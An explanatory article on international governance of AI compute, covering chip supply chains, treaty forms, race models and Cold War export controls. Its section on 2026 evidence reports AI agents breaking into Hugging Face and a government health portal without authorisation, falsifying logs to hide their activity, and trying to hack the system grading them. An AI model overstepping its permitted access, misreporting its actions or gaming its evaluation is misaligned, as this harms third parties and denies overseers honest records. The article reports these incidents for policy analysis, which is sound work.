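# International governance of advanced computing, and the lessons drawn from other technologies

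## What is advanced computing, and what could be governed internationally?

Advanced computing means the fastest processors of the day, and the machines and data centres built from them. During the Cold War these were mostly supercomputers for laboratories, armed forces and weather services, and Western governments restricted sales of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc. Today they are mostly the computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and researchers now dispute whether states should agree on common limits, and whether those limits should apply to the hardware, the AI systems built with it, or how people use those systems.

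### Compute, training and running

In this field, "compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on real numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine works, while total FLOP measures the size of a job.

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick for other chips, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022, six times the price of Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. If lawmakers set a fixed limit in FLOP, more buyers will therefore be able to afford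 to reach it every few years. Lawmakers also have to specify the precision of the arithmetic they are counting, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed.

AI developers use these chips for two jobs. In training, a developer starts with a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and has the chips process data and correct those numbers over and over until the model's output is good enough. Running the model (specialists say "inference") means applying the finished numbers to a user's request. The size of a training run follows from simple multiplication:

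total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s that each chip achieves × seconds of running time

Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though newer models may well have needed more. A single H100 chip at full speed would take about 16,000 years to do this computation, and 100,000 of them would take about two months. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer runs. Restrictions on chip sales affect the number and quality of chips a developer can use, but not how long it runs them.

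Answering a single request takes far less computation than training a model, but a popular model answers a great many requests, and the same chips can do both. FLOP/s is a less useful measure for running models than for training them, because running them depends more on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of its recent findings, includes an index that accounts for both factors. It shows the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute.

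Since 2024, the computing capacity that chip companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold in a year. Growth on this scale is one reason the old question of international governance has become urgent.

The other reason is what the models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), also from METR, used a larger set and raised that estimate by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version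 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models had by then reached that limit. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two days of office work.

### From a design to a data centre

According to Epoch AI, chips designed by the American company Nvidia made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. They also made up about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by then. The other four designers are Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, and Huawei of China. Nvidia's lead may have narrowed since. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter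 of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. For comparison, Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's total AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

A factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to turn the design into a chip. These machines print circuit features smaller than a virus, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them.

Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. For AI chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, though it is building others in the United States, Japan and Germany. Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, puts TSMC's share of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026 at 75%, Samsung of South Korea's at 6% and SMIC of China's at 5%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026)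 reports a rival analyst's figure for the second quarter, which is within a percentage point of Counterpoint's for that quarter. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies supply almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the market, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to SamMobile (2026). These shares can change quickly. Samsung had only 15% a year earlier. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

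Any of these stages can hold up the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the tightest, and Epoch expects that shortage to last through 2027. A government could restrict HBM or advanced packaging with little effect on other industries, but restricting the most advanced processor wafers would also affect phones and personal computers. According to the same data, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took about 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging at the end of 2025 and nearly all HBM, but only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers.

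The finished chips go into data centres, warehouses that hold thousands of them and draw as much power as a small city. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei has built a separate supply chain because American rules cut it off from TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

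That share could grow. Epoch's projection that it could fall to around 1% by 2028 assumes that Huawei gets no foreign memory. Manufacturers build HBM from DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory, and the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Making DRAM is a first step towards making HBM, though still far from making the best of it.

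Nearly all of these ownership and location figures are one institute's estimates from customs records, company accounts and satellite images, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the broad pattern is much more reliable. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control a stage of the chip supply chain that nobody else can yet replace, so a few governments acting together could restrict the supply of leading chips without a worldwide treaty.

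### What a limit could apply to

An international rule could apply to chips, data centres, training runs, finished models or their uses. The first three concern the inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a research report, argues for starting with inputs and gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters of chips can be detected because they need so much hardware and electricity. Chips are physical goods, so sellers can withhold them from particular buyers. Computing power can also be measured, and few companies make the hardware.

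**Chips.** A rule on chips governs who may make, buy or own them. The usual form is export control, a national rule that forbids the sale of listed goods abroad or requires a licence for it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 on sales to data centres abroad that third parties run. Such rules apply to new sales and do little about the roughly 20 million chips already in their owners' hands. The chips used to train a dangerous model are also identical to those used to recommend films.

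**Data centres.** A government can require the owner of a large data centre to register it, report on it or admit visitors. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits, without any right of entry, to cover 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Locating a data centre does not show what its chips are being used for.

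A rule on training runs sets an amount of FLOP above which a developer must notify an authority, pass safety tests or stop. Several governments already attach duties to models above such thresholds. But FLOP measures the computation used in training, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation. If the dangerous abilities of 2026 take a tenth of the compute a few years later, a threshold that stays the same will miss models that have them.

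A finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. A government can require a developer to guard the file, or to withhold it until someone has tested it. Once the developer has published an open-weight model, one whose learned numbers anyone may download, no authority can recall the copies. People still need hardware to run the model, so controlling chips gives governments some control over what users can do at scale, but very little over the use of a small model that fits on one machine.

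**Uses.** Finally, a rule can forbid particular acts, such as designing a pathogen with the help of AI, without restricting the technology itself. This approach burdens harmless users least, and most law treats most tools this way. But it requires authorities to police millions of users, and it comes too late if the harm arises during training or testing, before there are any users. It also does little when the user is a government that wants what the rule forbids.

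### From declarations to inspected treaties

States can put any of these limits into instruments that bind them to very different degrees. The loosest is a declaration, a joint statement of aims. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word to show that they intend no legal obligation, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But a declaration is a treaty if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, as Britain and China did in their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong.

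A voluntary code is more specific, because it lists actions that companies or governments promise to take, such as testing a model before release. Breaking these promises is not illegal, though it may damage a signatory's reputation or lose it customers.

Governments coordinate export controls by agreeing on similar lists of goods. Each government then enforces its own list at home, where an exporter who ignores it may face prosecution. The United States and several allies restrict the sale of EUV machines in this way. The agreement between governments is usually political rather than legally binding, so each can change its rules. The United States tightened its own rules on AI chips in 2023 and partly loosened them in 2025.

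A treaty binds the states themselves. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Becoming bound normally takes two steps. A government that signs shows that it intends to continue the process and accepts a duty, in the words of the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, to refrain from "acts that would defeat the object and the purpose of the treaty". The duty to carry out the treaty's terms comes with ratification, the formal act of consent, which usually follows a vote in parliament and any changes to national law. A state that did not sign at the outset can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. States that have ratified or acceded are the treaty's parties once it is in force.

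Even after a state consents to a treaty, it may have to wait, because many treaties enter into force only when a fixed number of states have consented, and some require particular states to be among them. The Vienna Convention itself did not enter into force until January 1980. A state may also attach a reservation, which exempts it from a provision, unless the treaty forbids this or the exemption would undercut the treaty's purpose.

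Amending a treaty requires the consent of all parties unless its text provides otherwise, which makes it difficult to keep a treaty up to date with hardware that improves every year. States can address this by agreeing on general aims in a framework convention and leaving specific obligations to later protocols. They did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

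The most demanding instrument is a treaty with an inspection agency. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its safeguards, the agency accounts for nuclear material, monitors it and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert it to weapons. This is a form of verification, which is how parties find out whether others are keeping an agreement, while enforcement is the response when a state breaks it. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council. It can also suspend technical assistance, call for the return of materials supplied to the state and suspend its membership privileges, but these penalties are modest. Governments decide whether to impose trade sanctions or use force, and they may disagree even when inspectors have clearly established the facts.

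## Is control of powerful computing a global coordination problem?

Even a government that can restrict the supply of chips has little obvious reason to restrain domestic companies while rivals abroad carry on. Many researchers therefore describe controlling advanced computing as a coordination problem, in which states acting alone produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together.

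The case for global coordination starts from a trade-off between safety and performance. When a developer uses staff and chips to test whether a model is safe, it has fewer left to make the model more capable. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) describes the same trade-off across many new technologies. Its examples include the Chernobyl reactor, whose designers seem to have favoured efficiency over safety, and technology companies that release products before protecting their users' data. The rewards of speed go mostly to the developer and its home country, while a serious accident could harm people anywhere, so developers have reason to take more risk than the world as a whole would choose. Governments usually deal with such problems by passing laws, but a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals, who can get ahead while domestic developers slow down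 to comply.

The case for global coordination grows stronger as the possible accident gets worse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers scenarios in which uncontrolled AI kills or disempowers all of humanity unless developers slow down enough for safety research to catch up. Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, concludes from this kind of danger that governments must globally restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its release. Many people find such scenarios far-fetched, but the same reasoning also applies, within limits, to smaller disasters.

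### A two-state illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. Each state that races adds a probability p of a disaster that costs both states L. A state that races alone gains G, and the state it leaves behind loses B. If both restrain, each scores 0. If both race, neither gets ahead and each bears the doubled risk. One state's scores are then:

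| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 0 | −B − pL |
| **It races** | G − pL | −2pL |

pL is the expected damage that a state does to itself by racing. If the other state holds back, racing is the better choice when G is greater than pL. If the other state races, racing is the better choice when B is greater than pL. Each condition can be true or false, so there are four possibilities.

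If G and B both exceed pL, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up at −2pL when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If G is below pL and B is above it, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. This is an assurance game. If B is below pL and G is above it, each state wants to be the only one racing, but would hold back if it were sure the other would race. This is a game of chicken. If G and B are both below pL, each state does better by holding back whatever the other does, so restraint needs no treaty.

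Now let L = 100, G = 10 and B = 30, and change only the risk:

| Risk added by each racer (p) | pL | Score for racing alone | Score for being left behind | Score if both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | −35 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20 | −10 | −50 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 40% | 40 | −30 | −70 | −80 | Restraint without a treaty |

Nobody knows the value of p, so the game each government thinks it is playing depends on the risk it perceives. Suppose two governments agree about everything except p, which one puts at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever happens, and the second, seeing this, will race as well. One sceptical government is enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid, and in that case evidence about the danger might achieve more than diplomacy.

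The games also call for different remedies. In the assurance game, a state restrains itself if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence it needs is (B − pL) / (B − G), which is 50% when p is 20%, 90% when p is 12%, and 10% when p is 28%. Verification can supply that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, verification is not enough by itself, because a state would race even if it were certain that the other was restraining itself. An agreement must therefore include penalties or rewards. Barrett (1999) notes that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, states cannot achieve the common good without a central authority. States that face each other repeatedly can do better, since each can respond to a breach by racing too. But this threat works only if they discover the breach in time and a single breach does not win the race permanently.

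Chicken does not arise with these numbers, because the loss from falling behind is larger than the gain from winning. If G were 30 and B were 10, a 20% risk would produce it. Each government would then have an incentive to look irrevocably committed to racing, which is dangerous because both may really be committed.

### How a race affects safety

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1,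 a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. This means a team does not mind who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one team reduces its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning when it would otherwise have lost is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it has made those victories more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at

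s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if µ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A higher µ raises it, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, which means that skill can add up to twice as much to a score as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

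| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. Full openness can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

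This is a problem for inspections, because inspectors who report on a rival's progress supply the information that makes teams reckless in the model. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) describes ways that information can instead reduce risk. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up. The usual example of overestimating a rival is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and whose physicists feared a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Openness is most dangerous where a very small lead decides the race. Inspectors could reduce the problem by checking whether a state keeps to an agreed limit without revealing how good its models are.

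The model also doesn't allow teams to stop or make agreements. It makes the large assumption that the race has a finish line, after which one team has won. If a rival can match each new AI system within months, coming first is worth less, and teams are less tempted to skimp on safety.

Better safety research does not always lower the risk either. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analysed two states that each decide when to deploy a dangerous technology. They found that making the technology safer also makes states more willing to use it, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. This effect is called risk compensation, and the two-state example above shows how it could happen. At p = 40%, neither state races and the risk is zero. If researchers halve p to 20% and the two states distrust each other, both race, and together they create a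 risk of 40%. If researchers get p down to 5%, both states certainly race, but the combined risk is only 10%. So safety research can increase the danger when it makes racing tempting but still risky, and reduces it again once the technology is safe enough. This is a reason to combine safety research with limits on deployment, but a poor reason to stop the research, especially if states are already racing.

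The position of the lagging state also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is weak, that state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is close to the leader, it cuts corners for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. A leader who keeps a bitter rival slightly behind may therefore be in the worst position.

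### Whose efforts count?

Neither model settles how many states have to take part. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007), a later book by the same economist, offers a way to approach this question. It divides global public goods, which are benefits such as a stable climate that nobody can be excluded from enjoying, according to whose contributions produce them.

Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, so one capable state can save everybody. It will probably do so if its own benefit exceeds the cost, though it may first wait to see whether another state will pay. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, since the disease can return from the one country that did too little. It is often an assurance game, because a country gains from finishing the job if all the others finish theirs. Slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort, the total of what all states do. This is closer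 to a prisoner's dilemma, because each state is tempted to leave the work to others.

Controlling advanced AI involves single-best-effort, aggregate and weakest-link problems. Finding a method for detecting deception by AI models is a single-best-effort problem, because every developer can use the method once somebody has published it. The danger of accidents in training is closer to an aggregate problem, because it grows with the number of careless projects. Keeping a model that can help design a pathogen off the internet is a weakest-link problem, because one developer can undo everyone else's caution by publishing it.

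Control of powerful computing is a weakest-link problem, but for now only a few countries could be the weakest link. A country without tens of thousands of AI chips cannot train a leading model, however lax its laws, and the United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute. In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Metzl argues that there should be no regulatory "black holes" anywhere, and that AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons are parts of one collective action problem that needs a new international body under the United Nations. That is more than is currently necessary to control computing. The concentration of compute will matter less as training becomes more efficient, however, and a problem that two governments could nearly solve in 2026 may need dozens of them later.

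### Could fewer actors solve it?

If so few actors matter, national law might be enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who can hardly be roused in time to save his forest. On this view the urgent problem is slow legislation. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and his own account of the competition supports giving national law priority. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports him as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. The closest race is between companies that Congress could bind with a single law. On these figures, American rules that delayed those companies by a few months would not give China the lead.

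Rules that delayed the leading country's developers by two years might end their lead. National law can therefore substitute for international agreement only for about as long as the lead lasts. National law is also a precondition for agreement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need a domestic system for reporting serious AI incidents before they could notify each other of them.

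A small club of states could go further by withholding chips from everyone else. Trager's 2022 article discusses a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons. He holds that no state acting alone can stop these weapons from spreading, because they will spread widely if any powerful actor lets them. Yet he sees an argument for letting a few states develop them, since those states would then want to keep others out, and for giving security guarantees to states that abstain. The AI supply chain makes such a club possible. But the club would limit how many states race to develop AI without slowing its own members, and most of the racing is happening in the country that would lead it.

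States outside the club can complain that it would entrench those already ahead. The two-state example leaves this out because it gives both states a score of 0 for mutual restraint. Suppose instead that p is 20% and that the weaker state gets −15 if both restrain, because restraint freezes the present balance. If it races alone, it gets −10. The weaker state will now race whatever the leader does, and the leader will race in response. To prevent this, the leader has to offer it something worth more than 5.

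*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither very small nor very large. The leader must also be willing to make the offer, and American politicians who regard AI as the key to military superiority will not readily give parts of it away.

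*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. This is a serious objection to an indefinite ban on AI research, which might require authorities to monitor every laboratory and every powerful computer. It is a much weaker objection to rules for a few hundred large data centres. The objection grows stronger as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, because limits would then have to be more intrusive.

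### Is there really a race?

The race may exist partly because people expect it. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has questioned whether an arms race is the right description of a contest in which winning could be fatal. If people believe that others will build dangerous AI regardless, they conclude that they may as well build it first, and their efforts then give the others reason to believe the same. In the example, when p = 20%, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and a state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to race will race too. Two states could therefore end up at −40 each only because each expected the other to race.

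*An easy coordination problem* applies a similar doubt to particular people. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei have all said that AI is a grave danger to humanity, and all four lead companies that are building it. If they discussed the matter and decided to pause together, what would stop them? Competition law restricts agreements between companies to hold back their products, and investors and ambitious employees could move to a fifth company. These obstacles are real, but they result from human choices, and governments can remove some of them.

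*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the harm of being left behind (B in the example). Amodei fears Chinese leadership in AI because China is an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. The paper argues that authoritarian rule describes how a government treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others. If so, B could be far smaller than American officials assume. But relying on this means betting that a future Chinese government with unprecedented capabilities would show restraint, and officials in Beijing have to make the same bet about Washington. Governments will tend to act on the more pessimistic estimate.

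The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI development is a decisive race. They regard AI as a normal general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose effects arrive slowly because firms and institutions need decades to reorganise around it. If so, a year's lead in building models matters little, since a state that is behind can still be first to use them well, and society has time to respond to accidents as they occur. If racing carries almost no risk of a shared catastrophe, states have no dilemma to solve, because racing does no harm even if it is every state's best choice.

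This is probably the best argument against treating powerful computing as a global coordination problem, and it may well be right about jobs and economic growth. It is weaker on harm that occurs during development, as in the incidents of 2026, because such harm can happen before hospitals and law firms adopt the technology.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did so during what VOA, citing Reuters, describes as a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nobody had authorised either intrusion, and neither required a hostile government or a malicious customer.

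The Australian case is the clearer evidence of an international problem, because the government that suffered the consequences had no say over how an American company tested or supervised its agents. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so that attack was primarily a failure within one country. Both sets of agents came from the same company, and stricter American rules might have prevented both incidents. The incidents show that accidents in AI development can cross borders, but cross-border harm alone does not show that states are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. A channel for reporting incidents, such as the one that the United States and China agreed on in September, suits this kind of problem but does not address a race between states.

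Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning. He describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual agents for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading it. No one was hurt, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. Amodei has unusual access to the technology, but no published test confirms his forecast. He is also concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development by helping to build their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

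Amodei's essay of September 2026 shares its central phrase with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to which it links. By pacing he means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting the training of models. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
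2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The reaction to Amodei's proposal suggests that belief in an unstoppable race is weaker than it looks. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Altman agreed on the day of publication that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents during development. Agreeing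 in principle is easy, so the companies' conduct is better evidence than their statements.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and the pace of development in general. He wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, whereas Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days.

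Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If there are six more generations of models, as he assumes, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

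Fourteen days is very little as a safety measure, but the gap between the two figures is what an assurance game would produce, in which a company accepts a long delay if its competitors share it and a short one if they do not. The longer figure is weaker evidence, because Anthropic gives up nothing by proposing a strict law until Congress passes one. Anthropic may also have commercial motives. Fudan University (2026) notes that observers linked the company's earlier call for a slowdown, in June, to its planned share listing, and Amodei himself mentions that critics have accused it of wanting rules that suit it. But postponing a model costs money, which makes the delay more convincing than the essays.

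All of this concerns companies in one country, and Amodei takes a quite different position on China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which would give them room to slow down, and reports that he thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

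In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi points out that this reason applies to a pause by America alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, and presumes that Amodei would answer no. The answer shows which of the two games someone is in. Someone who answers yes is in an assurance game and needs proof that China would comply, while someone who answers no wants to keep building even if everyone else stops, perhaps because the benefits seem large or the danger manageable.

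The American and Chinese governments look closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma than the companies do. President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said in a discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. As long as each side expects to gain more from racing than it risks, better inspections alone will not produce restraint. Either the governments have to see the danger as greater, or someone has to reward restraint.

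## What have export controls on computers and chips achieved?

The American government has offered China little reward for restraint and has instead tried to hold it back by restricting chip sales. Western governments have restricted computer sales to rival countries since 1949. These controls are the closest precedent for international control of computing, although most of them limited only the rivals.

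### Keeping computers from the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies founded COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods away from the Soviet Union and its satellites. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, officials met regularly in Paris and kept a common list of goods, and the committee could block a member's sale. Exporters needed to know that competitors in other member countries faced the same limits, because a ban that only one country observes mainly moves the business to other countries.

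Until the mid-1980s the controls covered nearly every computer bound for a communist country, though their strictness varied with politics. The Ford administration let an American company sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several such sales over Soviet human rights abuses and the invasion of Afghanistan.

In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its technology turned out to be very backward, and McLoughlin and Fergusson take this as evidence of COCOM's effect.

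The embargo was only one cause of that backwardness. Rival Soviet ministries had built incompatible machines, and the government then told its engineers to copy IBM's, working partly from a model smuggled in through Poland. Copying kept Soviet computers years behind IBM's. COCOM probably did less to create this weakness than to stop the Soviet Union from overcoming it through imports.

The controls also cost exporters money. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that controls on all goods cost American companies $9.3 billion a year. Controlling small computers soon became pointless, as factories in many countries were making millions of them. In January 1985 the United States freed models such as the IBM PC-XT from control because it could no longer keep track of them.

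### Supercomputers under guard

Supercomputers were easier to control because few companies built them. But by the early 1980s Japanese manufacturers had caught up with American ones, so the United States alone could no longer deny a buyer a supercomputer. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries. They were worried about nuclear proliferation as well as the Soviet Union, so the agreement also covered non-communist buyers.

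At first it covered the ten or so fastest machines, listed by name. According to Goodman and colleagues, a new version in 1991 replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and gave each government 30 days to review the other's licence applications. MTOPS is similar to FLOP/s, the measure analysts use for AI chips, but it also counts operations on whole numbers and adjusts for the length of the numbers.

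Under the agreement, close allies could buy supercomputers with few conditions, but riskier customers had to accept safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, software that audited its activity and limits on who could use it. The two governments generally refused sales to countries such as Iran. Two suppliers could impose these terms worldwide because buyers could not buy elsewhere. By 1990 several European companies were preparing to enter the market, and the agreement did not bind them.

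The suppliers also disagreed. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS to help American exporters, but Japan would agree only to 1,500.

### A limit that kept rising

Goodman and colleagues identified three conditions that must hold for any export control on computers: some problems that matter for national security require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

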